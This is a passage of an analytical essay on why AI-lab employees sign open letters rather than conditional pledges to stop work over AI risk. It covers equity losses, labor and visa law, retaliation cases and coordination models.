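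A signer might reply that failing to forbid autonomous weapons in a contract is not the same as agreeing to build them. Turner rejects this defense, arguing that Google chose terms that keep it from knowing. The wording doesn't settle the matter, because "support" could mean designing a weapon or working for any company that sells software to an army.

In an interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis denied having compromised and said that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. He said the principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner answers that Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons altogether, and that Hassabis co-wrote the February 2025 post announcing the removal of that ban. Google's management told staff that offering the company's commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible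 way to support national security.

Dean left in August 2026 to start a company with several colleagues. Google will invest in it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In a note later added to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that Dean honored his pledge by leaving, but concedes that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon. Dean said he left for the fun and freedom of a startup. If leaving for another reason three months later counts as keeping the pledge, then anyone who eventually changes jobs would seem to keep it too.

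More exact wording would have prevented much of this argument. A promise to resign if Google sold AI to a military without a binding ban on autonomous weapons would have made Dean's position in April clear. But far fewer people would probably have signed such a promise in 2018.

### Leaving one at a time

Turner resigned after Google signed the contract, and he was unemployed when he wrote his essay. At the time, the only other person he knew of who had left over the contract was René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security. *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"* (Collins, 2026) reported a director's resignation over Google's military contracts in June.

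More resignations followed. By August, multiple employees had publicly given the contract as their reason for resigning, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). In October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned over the company's military work (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave.

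These employees were willing to leave without any assurance that others would join them. A pledge might have let them find each other in April and leave on the same day, instead of over about six months, but nobody seems to have offered them one. But if Turner was right about the 100 engineers, a joint departure by people Google could replace might have changed little.

### The two cases side by side

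OpenAI's staff had the advantage on every row of the table, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most.

| | OpenAI, November 2023 | Google DeepMind, February to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Signing might rescue a pending share sale | Leaving meant giving up Google pay, and no known payout depended on stopping the contract |
| Safety from retaliation | Top executives signed, and refusing looked riskier than signing | Staff opposed a contract that top management wanted |
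| Clarity of demand | Replace the board and reinstate Altman and Brockman | The petition opposed deals that crossed certain red lines, while the April letter opposed all classified work |
| Place to go | Microsoft promised everyone a job | Nobody made a collective offer |
| Organizer | Murati and other executives, possibly with an investor's help | One research scientist and a few friends |

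## How much money would a signer put at risk?

An employee who resigns from a frontier lab usually gives up her unvested equity, meaning shares or options that become hers only if she is still at the company on set dates. She normally keeps what has already vested, but at a private company she often cannot freely sell vested shares, so she may not be able to use them for living expenses while she looks for work. If a walkout slowed the company down, its shares would probably fall in value, which would cost both the employees who walked out and the colleagues who kept working.

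A pledge to resign directly endangers only a signer's unvested equity, which is just part of the millions that lab staff may have at stake. Employees who can't easily sell their shares will find it harder to go without a salary, and a fall in the share price hurts employees whether or not they sign.

### What one employee would lose

Suppose an employee of the hypothetical 1,000-person lab has a $400,000 salary, $2 million of vested shares, and another $3 million of shares that will vest evenly over the next three years. Colleagues ask her to sign a pledge that takes effect at 200 signatures.

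If the pledge requires her to resign and she soon finds another job at the same salary, she loses the $3 million and keeps the $2 million. If it requires six months of unpaid leave, she loses $200,000 in salary. The company might also pause her vesting while she is away, which would delay the rest of her shares by six months. If she then quit before the end of the longer schedule, she could leave with up to $500,000 less.

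Refusing to work on one project costs her nothing unless the company dismisses her, in which case she loses the same $3 million as if she had resigned. If refusing a project or taking leave without permission carries a 10% chance of dismissal, that risk adds $300,000 to the expected cost of either.

On the day she signs, she also has to allow for the chance that the pledge never takes effect. The table leaves out any pause in vesting.

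| What she pledges to do | Expected cost once the pledge takes effect | Expected cost at signing, if the chance of that is 5% | Expected cost at signing, if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resign | $3,000,000 | $150,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Take six months of unpaid leave | $500,000 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Refuse one project | $300,000 | $15,000 | $150,000 |

With these invented numbers, resigning costs six times as much as unpaid leave and ten times as much as refusing a project. Losing unvested equity is therefore a strong objection to the resignation contract proposed on LessWrong, but a much weaker one to the May 2026 pledge, whose signers could use vacation days or a sabbatical. Whether anyone could compensate the signers also depends on which act they pledge. Replacing six months of salary for 200 people like her would take $40 million, which a few rich donors could conceivably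 raise, while replacing their unvested equity would take $600 million.

The table also suggests that equity should discourage people from keeping a pledge more than from signing one. With a 5% chance that the pledge takes effect, signing has an expected cost of $150,000, but once the 200th signature triggers the pledge, keeping it costs the full $3 million. Equity would therefore deter signing mainly among people who intend to keep the pledge, since someone who planned to back out would have little financial reason not to sign.

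### How easily could she replace it?

The $3 million is partly pay for work she has not yet done, so her net loss depends on what she would earn elsewhere. If a new employer gave her $500,000 of equity a year, she would recover half of the $3 million over the three years. But the employers most able to match a lab's pay are other labs, and joining one would defeat the purpose of stopping work.

Equity that has risen sharply since the company granted it is especially hard to replace. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91. The company sold shares at $83 when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. At those prices, roughly 37,500 options are worth $3 million after the $109,000 it costs to use them. Another company could offer a signer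 new options, but normally at its current share price, so they would gain value only if its shares rose too.

An employee who leaves alone can also wait for her next vesting date, but a signer has to act when the pledge takes effect. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, chose not to wait. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his equity to leave. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he told Axios that his stock options would have vested two months later. Anthropic went public at about that time.

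### Who can sell, and who could lose vested shares?

Google and Meta have traded publicly for years, so their staff can generally sell their shares soon after they vest. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic listed that November, leaving OpenAI as the only one of the five US labs without publicly traded shares.

OpenAI's employees instead rely on sales that the company arranges, like the one pending when the board fired Sam Altman. Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former staff had sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. According to The Wall Street Journal that December, OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee, so the $3 million in the example is plausible.

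Before its listing, Anthropic also restricted who could buy its shares. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) describes a warning that the company did not permit sales to special purpose vehicles, which pool money from outside investors, although many of these vehicles claimed to have access. Some employees still sold part of their holdings privately to investors before the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. "Illiquid" therefore often meant that staff could sell some shares on certain occasions, with the company's consent.

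OpenAI once put vested equity at risk too. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that they could lose their vested equity if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring and later signed *A Right to Warn*, refused, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. OpenAI then told former employees it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

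Under the old terms, the employee in the example might have lost all $5 million by resigning in protest, since it is hard to join a public walkout without criticizing the company. Even if OpenAI had let her keep the shares, it could have excluded her from the sales it arranged, and she might have had no other way to sell her shares.

But the penalty was for speaking, so it would also have discouraged former employees from signing a critical letter. *A Right to Warn* came out less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew the threat. The exit agreements therefore don't explain why staff later signed letters and not pledges. The May 2026 pledge and the resignation contract both came about two years after the withdrawal. Some employees may still distrust a company that once wrote such terms, particularly while it controls when they can sell their equity.

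### What did Anthropic's staff get in November?

Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026. At the offer price of $83, its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*).

That average is misleading because early employees hold so much of the total. Cameron cites an estimate by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each and that 600 hold more than $100 million. Fore cites a CNBC count of at least 400 for the richest group. If the first figure is right, the median employee has around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. These estimates also measure wealth on paper and don't separate vested from unvested equity. Someone whose $10 million is nearly all unvested could lose much more by resigning than someone who has owned the same amount for years.

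Like most newly listed companies, Anthropic has a lock-up, a period in which existing shareholders may not sell all their shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and Fore reports that they can sell another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes the following details from the prospectus:

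- Up to 315 million shares were free for sale on the first day. They belonged to directors and officers other than the founders, and to current and former employees and consultants.
- Four releases between December 15 and February 2 free about 1.3 billion more shares. These appear to be mainly for other investors.
- About 1.7 billion shares come free on the second full trading day after the annual results.
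- The rest follow in stages over the next year, roughly every two weeks after each earnings report.

If the employee in the example worked at Anthropic and the percentages applied to her vested shares, she could have sold $200,000 worth on the first day and could sell another $700,000 after the results. She would have to wait longer to sell the remaining $1.1 million. Leaving would not necessarily delay her sales, since former employees could also sell on the first day.

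The share price may change a lot while she waits. The stock opened at $111.50, and MarketWatch gives its closing price the next day as $88.30, a drop of about 21%. Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its own listing, which hurt employees who held on to them, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

### Does equity turn staff against a pause?

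Apart from what an employee would lose by acting on a pledge, there is a broader argument that employees who own shares will not want anyone to slow AI development, because their wealth depends on it continuing.

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a lab has a strong reason not to pause if it expects employees to revolt over their careers. If a lab suddenly paused work on its most capable models, the people training them might lose their roles, and some might lose their jobs. These employees tend to have high status and long-standing connections inside the company, so they could rally colleagues against the decision or threaten to join a rival, much as OpenAI's staff did when the board fired Altman.

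A commenter on the post argued that labs should pay staff mainly in money that would keep its value during a pause, because shares are a claim on future profits, which would shrink if the company stopped improving its models. Someone else suggested that labs buy back the shares they had already given out. The post also recommends advance notice of a possible pause, other projects for staff to move to, and several years of paid leave. Its author admits to knowing almost nothing about how labs are run, so the argument is based on reasoning about incentives rather than evidence of what employees want.

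Anthropic's prospectus offers some evidence that slowing down would be expensive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from it that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If investors believe this, a successful walkout at Anthropic alone could severely cut the share price. A walkout at all the major labs might do less damage to each one, because no rival would pull ahead. The May 2026 pledge takes effect only if every lab reaches its threshold, so it would give shareholders some of this protection.

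Still, a falling share price is an odd reason for an individual to refuse to sign. If 200 colleagues walk out and the price drops by 20%, an employee who stayed at work loses $1 million of her $5 million. She avoids that loss by refusing to sign only if the walkout would then fail. Her expected cost of signing a pledge to resign is roughly

*pL + qF*

where *p* is the chance that the pledge takes effect, *L* is what she loses by resigning, *q* is the amount by which her own signature raises the chance of success, and *F* is the resulting fall in the value of the shares she keeps. Suppose *p* is 5% and *q* is one in a thousand. Her unvested equity contributes $150,000 to the cost. The fall in the price of her $2 million of vested shares contributes only $400.

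The share price gives her a better reason to oppose the whole campaign, such as by talking colleagues out of signing. But it should also have discouraged people from signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which hundreds of Anthropic employees signed less than four months before the listing. This is only modest evidence against the argument, because many of those signers apparently did not want a pause, and a demand that one company stop immediately would test shareholders' loyalties much more.

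### Wealth, charity and people who left anyway

The argument about equity is weaker for lab employees who are already rich, as many may be. Losing $3 million means less to someone with $20 million in the bank than to someone with a mortgage and $50,000 in savings. Early employees who have sold shares are plausibly in the first group, but a recent hire whose millions are all unvested is not, and a company that has grown as fast as Anthropic may have many recent hires.

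Some employees also plan to give much of their money away. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised 80% of their equity to charity, which Fore reports could exceed $100 billion. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that some staff are considering donations worth millions.

The employees most willing to make sacrifices for others could have an unselfish reason to stay until their shares vest. If the employee in the example had promised her unvested $3 million to malaria charities, the charities would lose that money if she resigned, while her own household would lose nothing. She might reasonably think the money would do more good than her resignation.

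Anthropic has also tried to find out whether applicants care too much about money. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company asks candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. Applicants can give a reassuring answer without giving up any money, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would behave with millions at stake.

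Actual resignations are better evidence. Coxon gave up his equity with two months to go, and the Google DeepMind employees who resigned over the Pentagon contract presumably left some unvested stock behind. These cases show that equity does not keep everyone from leaving. But very few people resigned, and thousands of their colleagues, some with similar worries, stayed.

### What could the listing change?

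If people don't sign because their shares are illiquid, pledges should become more attractive at Anthropic during 2027, when employees will be able to sell shares and live on the proceeds through several months without pay. It is too early to tell, because most of the staff's shares were still under lock-up in early December.

Google offers a rough comparison. Its employees have been able to sell their vested shares for years, and no conditional pledge with a large following has become public there either. Difficulty selling shares therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may have mattered more at OpenAI and Anthropic.

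Making shares easier to sell might even reduce the demand for pledges. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility that staff would leave in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*. An employee with enough money can resign without waiting for 199 others. If the employees most worried about AI resigned one at a time, they would no longer be there to sign a pledge.

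When a lab's shares trade publicly, an employee who knows a walkout is about to begin could face accusations of insider trading if she sells before outsiders learn of it, because the news could move the share price. She would be safer selling well before the pledge nears its threshold, or after the walkout becomes public, when the price may already have fallen.

The listing did not speed up vesting. On November 20, an employee who had $3 million unvested on November 18 still had to stay at Anthropic to collect it, and the public price made it easier to see how much she would lose by leaving. The listing also gave staff another reason to stay. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of shares that pay nothing but carry votes on certain limited matters. Someone who resigned would presumably lose those votes.

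Her loss would shrink as her existing grant vested. If the pledge took effect two years after she signed, she would have $1 million left to vest instead of $3 million. But companies often give valued staff new grants before the old ones run out, and each new grant would increase the amount she would lose by leaving.

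## Could signers be fired, blacklisted or lose their visas?

An employee who can afford to give up her equity may still worry about how her employer will react. If she pledges to stop work for three months, she presumably hopes to come back, but the company might fire her. Other companies might then hesitate to hire her. If she is in the United States on a work visa, losing her job could also force her to leave the country.

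The risk of speaking up depends heavily on how many people do it together. This can stop a group from forming even when everyone in it would be safe once it had formed.

### How a safe group fails to form

In Cashman's example, one person has already signed a public letter against her employer's policy and doesn't mind being the only signer. Four colleagues agree with her but want others to sign too. The first colleague needs the letter to have at least two names, including her own. The second needs three, and the last two need five each.

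Two colleagues sign in turn, bringing the letter to three names. It then stalls at the exposure barrier. Whichever of the remaining two signed next would be one of only four signers, so both wait, even though all five people would be content to appear together.

The last two could agree to sign at the same time, but one might sign and the other back out. A custodian can remove that risk by collecting both signatures privately and publishing them together. The letter then goes from three names to five, so nobody is exposed in a group of four. Open signing can then resume, and a colleague who is willing to be one of six can add her name.

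Cashman describes an experiment that offers some support for this. In it, 298 Berkeley undergraduates voted on whether to let transgender women compete in women's college sports, where voting no was the controversial position on campus. Students were about half as likely to vote no when their names were attached to their votes as when they voted in secret. When they could instead choose how large a share of voters had to agree with them before their own vote became public, they voted much as they did in secret. But these students had nothing more to do once they had voted, whereas lab employees who sign a pledge still have to stop work.

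### What does US labor law protect?

The National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on joint action at work, gives employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", even if they don't have a union. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, cites a 1962 Supreme Court case in its guide *NLRA and the Right to Strike*. Workers without a union had walked out because their workplace was too cold, and the court held that their employer could not fire them for it.

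Those workers were protesting their own conditions, whereas lab employees who stopped work because AI might harm the public would mainly be objecting to what their company makes. The Act's definition of a labor dispute includes controversies over "terms, tenure or conditions of employment", according to DocsTeach's *Transcript of National Labor Relations Act, as Amended Since 1935*. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court read "mutual aid or protection" more broadly, saying it can include political appeals that affect employees' interests. But the court said some causes are too remote from those interests to count.

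The wording of a pledge could therefore matter. Labs are trying to automate AI research, so their staff could argue that a slowdown would protect their jobs. That argument fits the Act better than a warning about human extinction, although extinction may be what the signers care about.

The NLRB changed its position in a similar dispute. In 2019 Google fired several employees who had been active in protests, including some against its relationship with US Customs and Border Protection. The agency at first rejected the claims of three of them. In May 2021 its top lawyer reversed that decision and said Google "arguably violated" the law, according to Tech Newsday's *Google ‘arguably violated’ Law By Firing Workers, Says NLRB* (2021). Fortune (2021) reported that by that September the agency was arguing before a judge that Google had fired employees for protesting the border work. Google denied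 wrongdoing and eventually settled, so the case didn't establish whether the Act covers a protest against a customer.

The Act also excludes supervisors, whom it defines as people with authority to hire, promote, fire or direct other employees using their own judgment. Leading a research project doesn't automatically make someone a supervisor, but many senior researchers probably are. The directors and vice presidents who signed the April letter to Sundar Pichai would have little claim to protection. An organizer might recruit senior people because the company would miss them most, but they may also have the fewest legal rights.

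Signers' legal protection also depends on what they do. *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices* (Landry, 2016) explains that the NLRB and the courts protect full strikes but not partial or intermittent ones. The table applies these rules to the main forms a pledge could take.

| What signers do together | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Stop all work over their own working conditions | The company cannot fire them but can replace them |
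| Stop all work over the risks of AI | Unclear |
| Come to work but do only safety research | Probably no protection, because this resembles a partial strike |
| Walk out, return and walk out again | No protection under current NLRB decisions |
| Occupy the office and refuse to work | No protection |
| Resign | The Act does not get them their jobs back |

Refusing to work on one project puts much less money at risk than resigning, which makes it attractive to pledge, but it also seems to have less legal protection than a full walkout. The May 2026 proposal would let signers choose between these options, so two people who kept the same pledge could have different rights.

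Workers can lose their jobs even in a fully protected strike. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court said that employers may hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay or conditions. A replaced striker is legally still an employee and can ask for her job back when there is a vacancy. OnLabor says that for many strikers, being permanently replaced rather than fired is "a distinction without a difference."

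Strikers have stronger rights if they are protesting an unfair labor practice, meaning a violation of the Act by their employer. According to the NLRB, they can return to their jobs even if the company has to dismiss their replacements. If a lab illegally punished the organizers of a pledge, a strike against that punishment could be safer than the strike they had planned.

None of this helps most staff outside the United States. Google DeepMind's employees in London depend on British law, and researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek depend on Chinese law.

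### Sixty days to find another employer

Many foreign researchers at US labs work on H-1B visas, which tie their right to stay to a particular employer. Under federal regulations, someone who loses an H-1B job has up to 60 days, or until their authorized stay ends if that is sooner, to find a new sponsor, change to another immigration status or leave the country. Officials can shorten this period. The same rules apply to several other work visas, including the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability.

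Suppose the employee at the hypothetical 1,000-person lab is on an H-1B visa and her last day is March 1. A new employer has until April 30 at the latest to file a petition for her, and once it does, she can usually start work without waiting for approval. A well-known AI researcher could probably find a new employer in time. But her family's right to stay normally depends on hers, and if she is applying for a green card, she may have to repeat part of the process with the new employer.

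Under the regulations, an H-1B worker does not lose her status solely because she takes part in a strike or other labor dispute that stops work. Her status is at risk if the company fires her, or if she has pledged to resign. The regulations also don't extend her stay to make up for time on strike.

Labor law offers a fired visa holder little help within 60 days. Google fired Laurence Berland, who was involved in the protests, in November 2019. Fortune reports that the NLRB approved his settlement in July 2021, about 20 months later. In another dispute, an NLRB official certified a union election among Google contract workers in 2023, but the board took until April 2026 to find that Google had illegally refused to bargain. Google could still take the matter to court, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) explains. A citizen with savings can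 wait that long, but a visa holder may have to leave the country before anyone decides whether her employer broke the law.

A pledge's organizers could reduce this problem by excusing visa holders from stopping work or by finding them new sponsors beforehand. Excusing them would make a high threshold harder to reach. Finding sponsors might be expensive, since 40 people could need jobs in the same two months.

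### Do whistleblower laws cover a pledge?

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something. A signer promises to do something, so these laws fit her situation badly.

California has gone further than most places in protecting AI whistleblowers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the governor had requested, recommended clear whistleblower protections to make AI companies more transparent. About three months later, the state enacted SB 53, a law on frontier AI. It forbids AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the law's safety rules. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

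SB 53 protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out many of the people who train models. Covered staff must also report to particular people, such as the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with power over them at the company, so posting a warning online doesn't qualify. Other staff can use California's general whistleblower law, but that covers suspected violations of existing law, and building a dangerous model may be legal. *A Right to Warn* made this complaint about whistleblower protections in 2024.

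Federal whistleblower protections are piecemeal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so it might help someone at a listed lab who reported that the company had misled investors about safety. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) notes these payments and recommends similar ones for AI whistleblowers. It also suggests giving foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States reserves for people who help with criminal investigations.

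An employee who discovered that her company had hidden a dangerous test result could report it to the attorney general and also pledge to join a walkout. These laws would bar the company from punishing her for the report, but it might still be free to punish her for the walkout.

Another California law may help explain why open letters are popular. It forbids employers to control employees' political activity by threatening to fire them. Signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support a policy, is arguably political activity. Three months away from work would be much harder to describe that way.

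### How often have companies retaliated?

The clearest examples of dismissals after protests come from Google. It said the workers it fired in 2019 had seriously violated its policies and abused a trusted role, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In April 2024, it fired or suspended about 50 people after sit-ins at its New York and Sunnyvale offices over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government. Claims Journal reports that they complained to the NLRB.

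In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers who had worked on safety, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner gives a different account, which thezvi covers. He says the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security.

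Early in 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce pornographic content. CNN (2026) reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She called the accusation "absolutely false", and OpenAI denied that her dismissal was related to the concerns she had raised.

The most recent case is the most relevant to a pledge. On September 11, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy to be allowed to say so. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) identifies them as Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all regularly posted about AI safety.

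Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three researchers wrote in a letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave few details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

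In all these disputes, the company blamed something the employees had done, such as breaking a policy or sharing information, and denied punishing their opinions. Even if that is true, it should worry anyone organizing a pledge across several labs. An organizer would have to talk to people at rival companies, possibly about how their projects were staffed and who was essential to them. If her employer wanted to fire her, it might be able to cite those conversations without mentioning the pledge.

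Other critics have kept their jobs. Neel Nanda, who signed *A Right to Warn* under his own name, was still leading a team at Google DeepMind a year later. Jeff Dean remained Google's chief scientist for months after he signed the brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI staff also signed that brief, even though Anthropic's chief executive had dismissed OpenAI's approach to the Pentagon as "safety theater", as Fortune reports. Alex Turner, who campaigned inside Google against the Pentagon contract, resigned rather than being fired.

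These examples don't give a rate of retaliation. Dean's seniority may have protected him, and there is no public record of what happened to every signer of every letter. Studies of whistleblowers in other industries suggest much higher risks. Beri and Baker looked at 30 well-known cases between 1978 and 2020, and found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation and 43–57% suffered harm to their careers. But they sampled from lists of famous whistleblowers, whose cases may have become famous partly because their employers retaliated. Someone who reveals a fraud is also in a different position from one of 200 people who stop work.

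A count of dismissals would miss people who stayed quiet out of fear. Cashman points out that if fear keeps 100 employees from signing a letter, the company has nobody to punish and the record shows no retaliation. If a private pledge then lets them speak together, cases of retaliation could rise even though fewer people are being silenced. He also shows that a private list tends to add people with the most to lose or the least to gain from speaking. At a lab, these might include junior staff and visa holders, and readers could easily mistake their absence from a public letter for contentment.

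### Would other companies refuse to hire a signer?

Blacklisting means that several employers refuse to hire someone because of what she did at another company. None of the dismissals above shows blacklisting, because in each case one company fired its own employees. Fear of blacklisting is still reasonable, since rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, and only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

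Silicon Valley companies have secretly cooperated over hiring before. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Google, Apple and four others of agreeing not to recruit each other's employees, and the companies settled. They wanted to keep staff from leaving, not to punish dissent, but the case shows that employers can hide such an agreement from most employees for years.

Rivals have also sometimes hired people who left on bad terms. Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's long-term safety team, publicly accused the company of neglecting safety when he resigned in May 2024, and joined Anthropic the same month. Izmailov later worked at Anthropic too. In January 2026 OpenAI hired Barret Zoph just as Thinking Machines, a startup run by Mira Murati, was firing him. Murati told her staff that the reason was "unethical conduct", according to a report cited by Fortune (2026). Zoph was not a dissenter, so his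 case shows only that an employer's accusation need not end a career.

Labs compete hard for researchers and have reason to welcome one who has fallen out with a competitor, but less reason to welcome one who stopped work as part of a campaign against all of them. Even without an agreement between companies, a recruiter could read the published list of signers and decide that an applicant who had walked out once might do it again. This seems a more realistic danger than a secret blacklist, and it would be greatest for the pledge proposed in May, which covers seven labs.

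Blacklisting matters less to some signers than to others. A researcher who thinks nobody should be building more capable models may not want a job at another lab, but one who only wanted a three-month pause before going back to training models could lose her career.

### Why would a secret pledge be more frightening than a public letter?

Fear of being named does not by itself explain why employees have favored open letters over conditional pledges. Employees with only that fear should prefer a private pledge, because it keeps their names secret until enough people have signed, unless the custodian leaks the list.

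Employees may be more afraid of what follows publication. Many people signed *We Will Not Be Divided* and *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously, and they can stay anonymous for good. A pledge to stop work can keep a signer's name secret only until she has to act on it, because her manager would soon notice that she had stopped working.

A walkout also gives the company more reason to hit back. In Cashman's model, an employer compares what it would gain by breaking up a group with what retaliation would cost. If *d* is the loss to the employer when the group survives, *q* is the group's chance of surviving retaliation and *κ* is the cost of retaliating, the employer retaliates when

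*d(1 − q) > κ*

A group large enough to sign a critical letter safely can still be too small to strike safely. Suppose retaliation would cost a lab $10 million in bad publicity and departures, and a group of 200 has a 60% chance of surviving it. If a letter would cost the lab $20 million, the expected gain from retaliating is 40% of that, or $8 million, which is less than retaliation costs. If a walkout would cost the lab $100 million, the expected gain is $40 million, so retaliation is worthwhile. To deter it, the 200 would need a 90% chance of surviving.

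The comparison is less clear if retaliation means firing all 200. That would prolong the staff shortage that made the walkout expensive, so retaliating would cost the company more too. A company might do better to fire five organizers and quietly let everyone else return. This would frighten the organizers, but an ordinary signer could reasonably expect to keep her job.

The events of November 2023 fit well with the idea that fear keeps employees from signing, because OpenAI's staff had their managers' support and jobs waiting elsewhere, even if they were on visas. The Google DeepMind resignations fit less well, because those employees gave up their jobs with no group to protect them. Perhaps they were braver or richer than their colleagues, or could stay in the country without a sponsor.

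The threat of dismissal should also matter less to someone who has promised to resign, since she is prepared to lose her job. But she still has reason to fear discovery before the pledge takes effect. If the company learned about the list at 120 signatures and found a reason to fire her, she would lose her job without the walkout she was willing to give it up for.

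## If a pledge binds only when others join, why would anyone still hesitate?

A participation threshold can protect an employee from stopping work alone, but she still has to decide whether signing is worth the trouble. She may not bother if she expects the pledge to fall short of the threshold, and if enough colleagues reason the same way, it will fall short.

Companies and governments have a similar problem, since each may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but not before. Their reluctance also affects the employee's decision, because she may not want to stop work at one lab while the others carry on.

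### When does signing pay?

Cashman analyzes the decision as a game between two employees. Each gains *v* if both sign, because together they can speak safely. Signing costs *c*, which is less than *v*, and a single signature achieves nothing. If one of them thinks the other will sign with probability *p*, her expected gain is

*pv − c*

so signing pays only if *pv* is greater than *c*. If both expect the other to sign, both sign. If both expect the other to abstain, neither signs, and neither can do better by changing her mind alone. The second outcome is stable even though both would prefer the first.

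If signing involves no effort or risk, an employee loses nothing by adding her name, whatever she expects others to do. Even a little effort or risk can change that, because she takes it on whether or not the pledge succeeds.

For the employee of the hypothetical 1,000-person lab, *p* is the chance that at least 199 colleagues sign. She pledges six months of unpaid leave, which would cost her about $500,000, including the risk of dismissal. Taking part in a successful stoppage is worth $550,000 to her, so *v* is $50,000. She also sees a one in a thousand chance that the list leaks and she loses her $3 million of unvested shares, so *c* is $3,000.

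An employee should sign if she puts the chance of success above 6%. If everyone who shares her views puts it at 5%, nobody signs, and their pessimism proves correct. If they all put it at 50%, they all sign.

An open letter doesn't require the same confidence that others will join. Someone who signs a letter has made her point even if only 40 colleagues sign with her, whereas a pledge that needs 200 signatures has no effect with 40. This could explain why people who share the same worries sign letters and not pledges. It also fits what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when employees could watch the list of names grow and had little reason to doubt that others would sign.

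Nobody has measured what lab staff believe about *p*. The survey in the May 2026 proposal might have done so, and its running tally would have kept signers informed, but a tally of 12 after a month could have ended the campaign. Cashman notes a different weakness in a verified poll, which is that people who agree with a statement may still be unwilling to act on it.

Some signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement, hoped it would show colleagues how many others were worried. In comments that akrolsmir preserved, John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once staff in the US and China could all see that the others wanted to slow down. But signers could not tell from the list how many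 colleagues would stop work.

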